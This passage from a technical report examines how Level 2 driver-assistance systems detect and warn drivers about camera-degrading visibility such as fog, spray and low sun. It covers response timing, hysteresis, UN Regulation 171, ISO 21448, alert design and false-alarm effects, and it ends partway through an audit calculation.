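A rain sensor measures water on the windscreen, and the wiper setting gives a rougher measure of the same thing. Both are cheap and keep working when the camera's image is poor. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, separates conditions a car can counteract from those it can't. Wipers may clear general rain, headlights may compensate for darkness, and exposure settings may reduce some glare, but fog and airborne dust still obscure the camera's view.

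Rain alone is a weak predictor of whether the camera will lose the lane markings. In Yang and colleagues' data, the odds that the display showed "not detected" were 2.63 times as high on wet roads as on dry ones. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 10.34, so the true effect could be large or nonexistent. A wiper signal also doesn't identify a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped, when reflections can still hide the markings.

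Map data can add two checks. If the map shows a marked lane and the camera finds no lines, the view is probably poor, or a road crew has changed the layout. Software can also use the car's heading and the time to calculate when the sun will be straight ahead, so it can predict glare before the car reaches a bend. The map doesn't show whether clouds or a building will block the sun.

A good design combines these signals so that each covers what the others miss. The contrast estimate is needed to detect fog, because the lens is clean and the wipers may be off. The dirt detector matters most for a drop on the lens. The system should respond when any one reliable signal indicates a serious loss of visibility, because it will miss most problems if it waits until every signal indicates one.

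### The time budget

Detecting poor visibility helps only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond. The table shows how quickly distance adds up for a car that enters a fog bank at a constant 70 miles an hour. The times are illustrative assumptions.

| Event | Time | Distance into the fog |
|---|---|---|
| Obscurity begins: the visible road shrinks to 80 m | 0 | 0 |
| The system recognises it | 1.0 s | 31 m |
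| The system warns the driver | 1.3 s | 41 m |
| The driver takes over | 3.8 s | 119 m |
| The function ends | 4.3 s | 135 m |

A stopped car 80 metres inside the fog comes into view at the start of this sequence, and the moving car reaches it after 2.6 seconds, more than a second before the driver takes over. The system therefore can't rely on a warning alone. A driver who is already watching the road may brake sooner, and automatic emergency braking may help if the camera can detect the stopped car.

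The car also has to slow down, preferably before it enters the fog. Slowing from 70 to 52 miles an hour at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes 4 seconds and 110 metres. Recognition and warning take another 41 metres, so the system has to recognise the fog about 150 metres before visibility drops to 80 metres. It might do so from the way distant objects fade or from reports sent by cars ahead.

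Lane keeping should also stay on until the driver is ready to take over. If it switches off 2 seconds after the warning but a distracted driver needs 5, no one steers for 3 seconds. At the average drift of 0.44 metres a second that Nguyen and colleagues measured, the car would move 1.3 metres sideways in that time, enough to leave its lane. Switching off too late is also dangerous. In the OpenLKA recording of sudden heavy rain, lane keeping disengaged only after the car had strayed.

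In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the actual time from when an obscurity comes into view to when the system recognizes it, from recognition to the decision to stay on or disengage, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement. A carmaker could use the same list for any Level 2 system and record each interval separately for fog, spray, low sun and a dirty lens.

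### Comparing the responses

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on with a warning | A brief or mild loss of sight | The car keeps its speed, and drivers may learn to ignore the warning |
| Slow down | The visible road is too short for the speed but the lane is still clear | Traffic behind may not expect it |
| Lengthen the gap | Following another vehicle in rain or light fog | No help with a stationary obstacle, and other drivers may fill the gap |
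| Drop one function | Lane lines are unreadable but vehicles are still clear, or the reverse | The driver may not notice which function has gone |
| Hand over | The system can no longer steer or control speed reliably | The driver gets the car when conditions are worst |
| Refuse to start | The view is already poor when the driver switches the system on | The system is available for less of the drive |

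Keeping the system from turning on is the safest of these responses for the driver, who is already steering and has nothing to take over. Handing control back to the driver is the hardest to do well, because fog thick enough to block the camera's view may also keep the driver from seeing the road.

Lengthening the gap works only if the car also slows down. At 70 miles an hour, a three-second gap is 94 metres. If only 80 metres of road were visible, the car would lose sight of the vehicle it was following, and cruise control might then accelerate. At 52 miles an hour, the same gap is 70 metres, so the vehicle ahead stays in view.

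A car that slows by 18 miles an hour shortens the gap to the vehicle behind by about 12 metres if the following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, according to the formula used for false braking. In fog, that driver may react later. Slowing gently and early is therefore better than braking hard at the edge of the fog.

If the system turns off only one function, designers should choose carefully which one. A car that loses the lane lines in low sun but still detects traffic by radar can stop steering and keep regulating speed. The driver must then notice that the car is no longer steering. Automatic emergency braking should stay on in nearly every case, since it doesn't affect the driver until the system detects an imminent crash.

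The car in the fog bank could reasonably warn the driver, then slow to 52 miles an hour or less and widen its following gap to three seconds. If the visible stretch of road keeps shrinking, the car should keep slowing and ask the driver to take over while it can still detect some of the lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout and can brake or take over at any point.

### What frequent drop-outs cost

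If the driver has to switch the system back on after a drop-out, assistance is lost for longer than the fault lasts. Suppose poor visibility interrupts a system ten times an hour for 5 seconds each time. If the system resumes by itself, the driver loses 50 seconds of assistance. If the driver has to switch it back on and waits a minute after each fault ends, the loss is nearly 11 minutes, or 18 percent of the hour. Drivers may also stop switching it on.

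Interruptions in lane keeping can surprise the driver, especially in a bend, where the steering force disappears just when the car needs it. If the system rarely fails, the driver also gets little practice in taking over.

The best recent road data on interruptions are Yang and colleagues' figures for "not detected" readings on the display. Lane keeping may have continued to steer during some of these readings, so the figures do not measure how often it stopped working.

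| Make | Outages in the lane display |
|---|---|
| Honda | Median of 3 to 4 seconds on every type of marking; outages began 2.3 times as often on low-contrast lines as on clear ones |
| Hyundai | Median of 5 seconds on clear lines and 14 seconds on faded ones |
| Toyota | Outages began about eight times as often on covered lines as on clear ones but lasted half as long, about 12 seconds on average |

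The recordings were one-minute clips, and 63 percent of Hyundai's outages on faded lines were still going on when the clip ended, so the true durations are longer than the table shows.

The length of an outage can matter as much as the number of outages:

share of time available = average time on ÷ (average time on + average time off)

If a display works for a minute between outages, it is available 92 percent of the time when each outage lasts 5 seconds and 81 percent when each lasts 14. The total share of time without detection can also give a misleading picture of how well a camera detects lines. Toyota's display read "not detected" in 31 percent of seconds on clear lines but only 21 percent on faded ones, mainly because it switched back faster on faded lines.

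A vehicle's design seems to affect the display's status more than the road does. Yang and colleagues predicted the status from the vehicle model alone with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the markings, light, speed and other conditions raised the score only to 0.80. But the makes were also driven on different roads, so the comparison can't rank the makes fairly.

### Two thresholds and a delay

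A system with a single threshold will repeatedly restrict and restore a function when the visible range hovers near that threshold. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using one threshold to restrict the function and a higher one to restore it. They usually also add a delay before restoring it. For example, a system might restrict a function when the visible range falls below 80 metres and restore it only after the range has stayed above 110 metres for 10 seconds.

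| Time | Estimated visible road | One threshold | Two thresholds and a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 120 m | Normal | Normal |
| 5 s | 78 m | Restricted | Restricted |
| 10 s | 84 m | Normal | Restricted |
| 15 s | 76 m | Restricted | Restricted |
| 20 s | 95 m | Normal | Restricted |
| 25 s | 79 m | Restricted | Restricted |
| 30 s | 115 m | Normal | Restricted |
| 40 s | 118 m | Normal | Normal |

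The single threshold changes the function's state six times in 40 seconds, and the second design changes it twice. But the second design makes the function less available, restricting it for 35 seconds instead of 15.

The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the error in the estimate. In the worst of Ding and colleagues' simulated results, a true range of 80 metres produced readings as high as 101. Such a reading would switch the function back on if the restoring threshold were 90 metres, but not if it were 110.

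The delay should mostly apply to restoring the function. Delaying a restriction also filters out brief errors, but, as with emergency braking, the car travels distance it may need during the delay. After a sudden, severe loss of camera visibility, the system should restrict the function immediately.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets rules for approving driver control assistance systems, its name for Level 2 systems. It entered into force on 22 September 2024 in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The carmaker must declare the system's boundaries, meaning the limits within which the system is designed to assist the driver and the conditions that affect it. The regulation's guidance list includes fog, precipitation, light and the availability of lane markings.

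In its original text, the regulation requires the following:

- The system must aim to detect its boundaries. When it finds that it has passed one, it must go to stand-by, tell the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way.
- If it detects that a boundary is approaching, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time".
- The carmaker must prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by, which in practice calls for something like the two thresholds above.
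- The system must be able to detect failures such as a blocked sensor, and reduce its help gradually where that is safe.
- It may become active only if it has not detected that it is outside its boundaries.

If a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking as the system reaches its limits, the system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support. It must keep helping as far as it can while it warns the driver.

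UNECE uses the word "aim" for duties that a system may not always be able to fulfil, so an approved system may still fail without warning. A carmaker may even declare a boundary that its system cannot detect, provided it documents this and convinces the approval authority that the system still operates safely. If a camera system can't detect when glare has blinded it, its approval therefore depends largely on how demanding that authority is.

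The regulation also sets no minimum visible range, no recognition time and no figure for "appropriate lead time". Physical tests take place in conditions that allow the system to activate. For untested conditions within the system's boundaries, the carmaker has to satisfy the authority in an audit, so a system can gain approval without a track test in fog.

The system's response depends partly on the visibility limit the maker declares. If the limit is 80 metres of visible road, the system has to go to stand-by when visibility falls to that distance. If the maker designs the system to slow down in fog and declares a lower limit, the system can stay active at 80 metres, but the maker has to show that this is safe.

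The yearly report is the regulation's most useful provision for measuring drop-outs. Carmakers must tell the authority how often their systems deactivated themselves because of a failure or because they passed a boundary, along with the related hours or distance. These figures would give a true drop-out rate, which the display data cannot. The regulation does not require carmakers to split the count by weather or to publish it.

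GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists two possible changes to the rules on system boundaries. A March 2026 draft would alter how systems behave at their limits under the later 01 series of amendments. An April proposal, for discussion at a UN working group in May, would amend the boundary paragraphs of the original version.

### What ISO 21448 adds

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from the limits of a design rather than from a broken part, such as when the sun blinds a camera that is working as designed. It applies to emergency systems and to automation from Level 1 to Level 5. It provides a framework and guidance, whereas Regulation 171 sets conditions for approval. ISO currently lists the standard as due for revision.

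Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted*, summarise its steps. Applied to low sun, they work like this:

1. Describe the function and identify the harm it could cause, such as steering out of the lane.
2. Set a level of remaining risk that would be acceptable.
3. Look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, such as a camera image that turns white in low sun.
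4. If the risk is too high, improve the system or restrict the function, then repeat the analysis.
5. Test the known dangerous situations, and search for unknown ones on real roads.
6. After the car goes on sale, monitor whether the estimate of risk was right.

For the fourth step, ISO has separate clauses on modifying the system, restricting functions and handing over authority. The standard's 2019 forerunner (ISO, 2019) gives examples that match the responses above. It suggests reducing lane keeping when the sensors can't clearly detect the lane. If the afternoon sun blinds the camera, the car can continue with restricted authority, using radar and other sensors. If a snowstorm blinds every sensor, the system prompts the driver to take over.

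When the sun blinds its forward cameras, a vision-only car has no radar to fall back on, so it has to slow down using what little the image still shows or hand control to the driver. It therefore needs to detect when its camera images degrade earlier and more reliably than a car with radar does.

### What makers say their cars do in rain and fog

The manual warnings from Polestar, Tesla and Nissan described earlier give no figures for visibility, rainfall or reduced top speed. A driver in thickening fog can't tell from them whether the car will slow down, hand over control or continue at 70 miles an hour.

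A fuller account would contain the information NHTSA requests in its letter to Tesla. The agency, which is investigating nine crashes in reduced visibility, asks Tesla to list the conditions in which Full Self-Driving (Supervised) stays on, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. It also asks for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Anyone could then use those distances in the stopping formula to calculate a safe speed.

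Regulation 171 partly achieves this for drivers by requiring carmakers to explain, free of charge and in plain language, the system's boundaries and what the car does when it reaches or passes them. A general phrase such as "heavy rain" could meet that requirement, but a statement such as "above 50 miles an hour, the system needs 80 metres of visible road" would be far more useful, as long as the car can measure that distance.

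## Warning the driver of reduced capability

A driver travelling at 70 miles an hour in heavy spray has no time to look up the system's limits in the manual, so the car has to warn them when its capability drops. The driver then has to notice, understand and believe the warning. Designers have to decide what information the warning gives, when it comes, whether the driver sees, hears or feels it, how urgent it seems and whether the driver can dismiss it.

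### What to say, when and how

A complete warning gives the cause, the lost function and the action needed, for example "Spray on camera. Steering assistance ending. Steer now." When time is short, the action matters most, because a driver can steer without knowing why. The lost function matters whenever the car drops one function and keeps another, because a driver who sees only "assistance limited" can't tell whether the car is still steering.

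Drivers who know the cause of a warning can predict the next one, but the cause is the easiest part of a warning to leave out. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, describes an experiment in which drivers received requests to take over where lane markings ended, where temporary markings required a lane change, or where the road curved sharply. The drivers took over, but most could not explain the request. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, showed 80 people videos of the dashboard display in a 2017 Mercedes. Many people without training did not realise when lane centering was inactive, and even trained people often could not explain why it was inactive.

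In a review that Hopkins cites, experimenters gave warnings between 0 and 30 seconds before the automation failed, 6.4 seconds on average. Drivers took 2 to 3.5 seconds to react. When the warning came later, they reacted faster but controlled the car less well. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels 200 metres in 6.4 seconds, much farther than a camera can see in thick fog, so the system has to warn the driver while the view is still getting worse.

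A light alone is easy to miss because the driver has to be looking at it. In the studies that Hopkins reviews, drivers reacted faster to vibration than to light or sound alone, and faster still to light and sound together. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, an evidence review published by the UK government, also recommends feedback through more than one sense. Spray and wet tyres are noisy, so an urgent warning in rain should add vibration in the wheel or seat. *Feeling Uncertain* found that, in low visibility, touch signals worked better when they conveyed uncertain detections than when they left out detections below a confidence level.

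A warning's urgency should match the action the driver needs to take. Drivers generally read yellow or orange as caution and red as an instruction to act at once. Hopkins first drew a takeover symbol with red hands on a steering wheel, then changed the hands to orange after specialists who tried the design concluded that red could suggest a failure already in progress.

Letting the driver dismiss a message reduces annoyance, but it can remove the only sign that the system is impaired. A sensible compromise is to let the driver close the text of a mild warning while a small symbol stays on as long as the problem lasts. The driver should be able to end a takeover request only by taking over.

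### A continuous display or one late alarm

A single alarm warns the driver only when they have to act, whereas a continuous display shows throughout the drive how reliable the system is, so the driver can see a problem developing. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a continuous display of what cruise control could handle. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs*, displayed the uncertainty of a self-driving car. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a symbol that appeared only in unclear situations. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of a continuous display, and Hopkins compared a continuous display with a single alarm.

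All five experiments took place in driving simulators. In the table, "time to collision" means the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their speed.

| Study | Drivers and task | Display | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seppelt and Lee | 24 drivers following a car with adaptive cruise control, in rain and in dense traffic | A shape that moves and grows as the gap closes | In traffic, no collisions with the display and five without; no benefit in rain |
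| Beller and colleagues | Automated driving with side tasks | A doubtful face, 3 seconds before an unclear situation | Shortest time to collision rose by 1.1 seconds |
| Helldin and colleagues | 59 drivers of a self-driving car in snow | Seven bars | Drivers took over sooner but looked away from the road for longer |
| Kunze and colleagues | 34 drivers on a foggy motorway, with a search task on a tablet | A heartbeat that speeds up from 50 to 140 beats a minute | Shortest time to collision was 2.77 seconds with the display and 1.64 without |
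| Hopkins | 36 drivers using cruise control and lane keeping, with a side task | Seven bars, or a single alarm 6 seconds before a failure | Drivers took over about 2 seconds sooner with the bars than with the alarm |

Hopkins's experiment is the most useful for choosing between the two designs. With the bars, 94 percent of drivers took over before a failure they could predict from the road, and 82 percent before one they could not. With no display, 18 percent and 0 percent did. Both groups heard the same beep six seconds before each failure, so the advantage probably came from the bars, which began to fall earlier. Hopkins had taught the drivers the system's limits and tested them on these beforehand, so ordinary owners may do worse.

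In Seppelt and Lee's traffic test, the car ahead sometimes braked harder than cruise control could match. Fixed lines on a display marked the limit of the system's braking, and drivers who had the display braked sooner and more often. All five collisions happened in the group without the display, but this is weaker evidence. That split would occur about 3 percent of the time if the display made no difference, and one driver may have had several of the collisions. The experiment also included 44 failures in each 20-minute drive, far more than a driver would meet on the road.

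The same display failed in rain partly because of its design. As the rain grew heavier, the shape faded from bright yellow to light grey, and it froze whenever the simulated radar lost the car ahead. Seppelt and Lee concluded that fading was a poor cue because it hid the freezing. A degradation warning should become easier to see as the sensors get worse. The rain test was also less informative because drivers used cruise control too little to experience many failures.

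A continuous display also takes up some of the driver's attention. In the 80 seconds before the takeover request, drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study spent 12 percent of their time looking at the heartbeat display. They reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking it. They also completed fewer side tasks than drivers without the display, even in clear weather. But they looked at the road more when the fog thickened, and their trust in the system fell with visibility, while drivers without the display trusted it equally in clear air and in fog.

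Drivers in Kunze and colleagues' study took over in 2.09 seconds with the display and 2.36 seconds without it, a difference that could be chance. But when a stopped car appeared, drivers with the display steered more gently and kept farther from a crash, probably because they already knew where the surrounding traffic was. Measuring only reaction time would have missed most of this benefit.

Helldin and colleagues found that some drivers watch the road less when they have a continuous display. Similarly, Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026) reports that when people had everyday tasks to do in an automated car, an uncertainty display on its own could reduce their attention to driving and lead them to misjudge the situation. Combining the display with interruptions to the task looked more promising. Seeing Machines sells driver-monitoring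 technology, but it also calls for further research in its summary.

Showing drivers the system's uncertainty has had inconsistent effects on trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) points out that it raised trust in Beller and colleagues' study but lowered it in Helldin and colleagues'. A change in average trust alone can't show whether the display helped, because trust should be high on a clear road and low in fog.

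Simple displays seem to work best. In one experiment Hopkins describes, drivers shown a bar that turned from green to yellow to red braked 4 seconds sooner when cruise control failed. In another, drivers liked a detailed display with six indicators but spent more time looking at it than at the road.

Newer research also looks at showing drivers what the car has detected. In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, 2026), 48 people used a simulator that projected information onto their view of the road. Cues about what the system had detected improved awareness of the situation most, while cues about its planned manoeuvre did more to match trust to the system's ability. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that sharing the car's view of complex city traffic made drivers switch the automation off less often, without slowing their takeovers. Such a display might increase use of a system without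 making it less safe.

Most of these experiments gave people a side task or let the car drive itself. A Level 2 driver must watch the road throughout, so the benefit may be smaller, and a display that draws the driver's eyes off the road may do more harm. The best-supported design for Level 2 is a small, simple indicator near the driver's line of sight that shows how well the camera can see, plus a separate alarm when the driver has to act, as with Hopkins's bars and beep.

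### How false alarms erode the response

An alarm with a low error rate can still sound often. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes an experimental system that uses sound to detect hazards that a camera cannot see. When the system was set to falsely flag no more than 1 percent of short stretches of recording, it produced 58 false alarms per hour of safe driving, and at 5 percent it produced 262. The recordings contained only about six minutes of safe driving, so the figure of 58 comes from six alarms. But even a tenth of that rate would mean a false alarm about every ten minutes.

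People who hear many false alarms stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that most people respond to an alarm about as often as it proves to be true. A simple calculation shows what this can do to a warning:

share of real problems that get a response = share detected × share of alarms that are true

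| Design | Real problems detected | Alarms that are true | Real problems that get a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm | 95 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent |
| Selective alarm | 80 percent | 80 percent | 64 percent |

The selective alarm misses four times as many problems but gets more than three times as many responses. Drivers may not match their responses so exactly on the road, where they can often look up and check, but the effect goes in the same direction.

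False alarms make people less likely to act when an alarm sounds, while misses make them less willing to rely on its silence, so they check for themselves more often. Some extra checking is useful in a driver who is supposed to be watching the road. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms did more damage than misses in a laboratory task, because they reduced both the response to alarms and the trust in silence. A miss can still be the worse error in a single drive, since the driver gets no warning.

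Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid has to be to help people. Below about 70 percent reliability, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. Designers can't apply this figure directly to a warning for rare events, because it describes how often the aid is right overall, including when it is silent. In the earlier example with degraded markings only 1 percent of the time, a lane display like those Yang and colleagues studied would be right in about 84 percent of seconds, well above the 70 percent threshold, even though only 3 percent of its warnings would be correct.

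In a simulator study of collision warnings, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) separated random alarms from unnecessary ones whose cause the driver could see. Random alarms reduced drivers' trust and response, but the unnecessary alarms did not. This is another reason for a warning to name its cause, since a driver who reads "low sun" while squinting can understand the warning even if the camera is still working adequately.

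Trust also recovers slowly. In Seppelt and Lee's experiment, the rain grew heavier and then eased, so drivers experienced each level of sensor failure twice. They used cruise control less the second time, although it worked just as well. A burst of needless warnings early in a storm could therefore reduce use of the system after the weather clears.

### How often drivers switch the functions off

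Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealers for service. In 2016, Reagan and McCartt reported that lane departure warning was on in only about a third of 184 Hondas. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) covered 983 vehicles from several makers and found lane warning or lane keeping on in 51 percent of them, and front crash prevention on in 93 percent.

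Frequency probably explains much of this gap. A lane warning can sound several times in one drive, often when the driver has crossed a line on purpose without signalling, while a collision warning is rare. But researchers can't tell a driver's reason from the setting alone, so they have to ask. Klingegård and Larsson's *System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA* draws on a 2021 survey that asked 1,822 Swedish drivers why they use or avoid such functions.

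The American counts predate most cars now on sale, and rules on default settings have changed since then. In the European Union, new cars must start every drive with emergency lane keeping switched on, so a driver who dislikes it has to turn it off each time. This requirement raises the share of cars with the function on but does not improve its warnings.

False braking can put drivers off using the system more than a false chime can, because the car acts on the error. The Tesla owner interviews described earlier show how drivers may react, but not how many do. A carmaker could find out by comparing each driver's cruise control use in the month before and the month after a logged false braking event.

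In *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025), 27 drivers remained highly responsive to alerts to pay attention over 14 months and 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system engaged, about 13,000 miles each. A driver can stop an attention alert at once by looking up, but can't stop the rain that triggers a visibility warning. Drivers may therefore lose patience sooner with a visibility warning that repeats throughout a storm.

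### What makers' messages leave out

Owner's manuals list the messages that appear when a camera cannot see well enough. The wording varies by model and year, but these examples are typical.

| Maker | Cause given | Lost function given | Action given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Reduced front camera visibility | Cruise control | None |
| Honda | None directly | Some driver assistance systems, not named | Clean the windscreen |
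| Hyundai | Camera obscured | Forward safety system | None |
| Subaru | No camera view | EyeSight | None |

None of the four messages gives the cause, the lost function and the action together. Only Honda's includes an instruction, to clean the windscreen, but that doesn't help in fog, and the driver would have to stop to do it. Hyundai's and Subaru's messages give the cause clearly, but the driver has to know what the named system includes. Subaru's EyeSight, for example, covers automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control as well as lane functions. A Tesla driver has to work out that Autosteer is unavailable too, because it runs only with cruise control.

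All four messages also describe a function that has already stopped. A driver needs a different message when the function is still on but the camera's view is getting worse, because early action helps most then. A message such as "Fog ahead of camera: slow down and be ready to steer" would fit on the same screen.

### Tesla's quieter alert

Tesla has an alert, "FSD Degraded", for when Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is still running but with reduced capability. In 2024 a software update changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla why it made the change, which measurements it used, and whether it had tested the effect on safety and on drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. The agency gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply.

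One argument for a quieter alert is the cry-wolf effect. Poor visibility is common, and drivers would soon take less notice of a red message with a chime if it appeared in every shower. Yellow is also more accurate if the car is still driving and the driver only needs to take more care. Keeping red and sound for takeover requests makes those requests stand out, following the same reasoning as Hopkins's choice of orange. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, so in principle a reminder on the screen is enough.

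The case against is that a silent message works only if the driver looks at it. Suppose a driver glances at the screen at irregular moments, once every 10 seconds on average. The chance of a glance within *t* seconds is

1 − e^(−*t*/10)

In the earlier fog-bank example, the car reaches the stopped vehicle after 2.6 seconds, and the driver has a 23 percent chance of seeing the silent alert by then. With a chime, nearly every driver would know within a second that something had changed, though not all could react in time. The drivers who most need the silent alert are the least likely to see it, because they are looking at a phone or relying on the car to watch the road.

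NHTSA's letter gives some reason to take this objection seriously. The circumstances reported in the nine crashes under investigation suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene. The agency does not claim that the change to the alert contributed to any of the crashes. To find out, it asks how many visibility alerts each car gave during the drive that ended in the crash, whether these were silent, audible or not shown to the driver, and how long before the crash the last alert came.

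Drivers may also misread an alert because of what they already believe about the system. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who has read this may dismiss a yellow "FSD Degraded" message as a technicality, but "Camera cannot see far enough. Slow down" would be hard to misread.

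Tesla had options between the old alert and silence. It could have kept the yellow colour with one short chime when the problem began, and red with repeated sound when the driver had to take over. Tesla could have tested the options by giving the chime to a random half of its cars, then comparing how soon drivers slowed down or took over, how many crashed, and how many stopped using the system. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the kind of data such a test would need, including each alert's trigger threshold and sound level, and whether the driver can swipe it away. NHTSA also asks what Tesla gave up when it reduced false detections of poor visibility, because a system that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more fog.

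### What safety ratings demand of alerts

Consumer ratings push carmakers to improve alerts, but mainly those about the driver's attention. In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards for partial automation. To score well, a system has to monitor the driver's gaze and hands. When the driver stops paying attention, it has to give more than one kind of alert, such as a message with a sound or vibration, and make the alerts more insistent if the driver does not respond. If there is still no response, it has to slow the car and call for help. None of the first 14 systems rated earned the top rating, and 11 earned the lowest.

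A system could meet all these alert criteria without ever warning the driver that its camera is blinded. The ratings still matter in poor visibility, because a driver who is already looking at the road relies less on a visibility warning. The principle of alerting the driver through several senses and escalating the alerts also applies directly to these warnings.

Euro NCAP covers more of the problem in its separate grading of assisted driving, introduced in 2020. It assesses how clearly the car shows whether assistance is on, whether the maker's advertising exaggerates what the system can do, and what happens when a sensor fails or is blocked. A blocked sensor is an easier case than spray or low sun, however, because the change is complete and lasting. For weather, Euro NCAP's crash avoidance tests accept the maker's own field data, which cover whether the function works but not whether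 the driver understood a warning.

A rating could fill this gap by scoring how well people understand the message. Assessors could show it for two seconds to people who have never driven the car, then ask them what has stopped working and what they should do. A message that most people misunderstand would lose points even if it appeared early.

### From light rain into heavy spray

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 miles an hour in light rain and comes up behind a line of lorries. Their spray shortens the visible road by 5 metres every second. The table shows a possible sequence of warnings, with speeds at which the car could stop on a wet road within the distance visible.

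| Time | Visible road | Car's response | Message | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spray | 200 m | Normal driving at 70 mph | None | Small green camera symbol |
| 0 s | 170 m | No change | "Rain: camera view reduced" | Symbol turns yellow, no sound |
| 4 s | 150 m | Slows gently to 60 mph and widens the gap | "Heavy spray: slowing to 60" | Yellow, one chime |
| 10 s | 120 m | Slows to 48 mph | "Poor view: be ready to steer" | Yellow, one chime |
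| 14 s | 100 m, lane lines fading | Keeps steering as well as it can | "Steer now: camera losing the lane" | Red, repeated tone, vibrating wheel |
| Driver steers | 80 to 90 m | Fades out its steering | "Lane keeping off: you are steering" | Yellow, no sound |
| After the spray | Above 110 m for 10 s | Waits for the driver | "Lane keeping available" | Green, no sound |

The first chime comes 10 seconds before the driver has to steer, so the red alarm should not surprise the driver. A driver who needs 2 to 3.5 seconds to react to the alarm is steering by 17.5 seconds, just before the view shrinks to 80 metres. If the driver does nothing, the car should make the alarm louder, switch on its hazard lights, and keep slowing and steering for as long as it can detect the lane.

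The driver can close the text of any yellow message, but the symbol stays on until the camera's view improves. The red alarm stops only when the driver steers. Each message names one thing the driver can check by looking up, so that a needless warning still makes sense.

Spray comes and goes, so the system also needs to limit how often chimes repeat. A driver who passes eight lorries in ten minutes could hear 16 chimes. Limiting each yellow chime to once in ten minutes would reduce that to two, while the symbol would still change colour with the view. The limit must not apply to the red alarm, which should sound whenever the driver has to steer.

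The team should test the yellow and red warnings against different standards, because a needless yellow symbol only draws a glance, while a needless red alarm startles the driver and makes the next one less believable. The system can therefore show the yellow symbol on weak evidence. In trials on wet roads, the team should record every red alarm, check the video to see whether the camera was really losing the lane, and raise the threshold if most of the alarms were false. It should then repeat the drives to check that the red alarm still comes early enough when spray does hide the lane.

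## Checking whether production cars give the warning

Two public audits have checked whether production cars warn the driver when the camera loses sight of the road. Yang and colleagues compared the lane display of 13 models with other signals, second by second. NHTSA examined crashes of Teslas in glare, fog and dust, and looked for alerts before the crashes.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

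Yang and colleagues used one-minute clips from the difficult-driving part of OpenLKA. Only 16 of the 41 models in those clips send out a lane status that the team could decode. The team dropped a Honda Civic with an unreadable left-line signal, a Toyota Corolla logged too slowly, and a Toyota Alphard whose status never changed. Dropping the Alphard was reasonable, but a permanent silent failure would also produce a status that never changes.

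This left 39,800 seconds of driving, about 11 hours, on 89 routes. The sample covers eight Toyota and Lexus models, four Hyundais and one Honda. For each second, the team recorded three signals:

- **Display:** whether the car's lane status read "detected" or "not detected".
- **Independent camera:** whether openpilot's confidence in the lane lines was below 50 percent.
- **Driver:** whether the driver turned the wheel unusually hard in the next 3 seconds, meaning with more force than in 95 percent of that car's seconds.

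Any of the three signals can be wrong, but the team could still estimate each one's accuracy from how often they coincided. There are seven unknowns: the share of degraded seconds, and a sensitivity and specificity for each signal. Three signals produce eight possible patterns, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers, one for each unknown. Two signals would not be enough, because their four patterns supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

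Openpilot's confidence was low in 4,054 of the 37,353 seconds usable for this comparison (11 percent), and the display read "not detected" about 20 percent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 2 percent of seconds. They coincided in 1,818 seconds (4.9 percent), which suggests that both were responding to the same thing.

To find the seven values, the software starts with a guess. It calculates how likely each pattern is to come from degraded markings, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats until the values settle. Take a second in which the display reads "detected", openpilot's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard. With the final estimates, the probabilities of a second that is degraded or not degraded and shows this pattern are:

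- Degraded: 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.039
- Not degraded: 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.007

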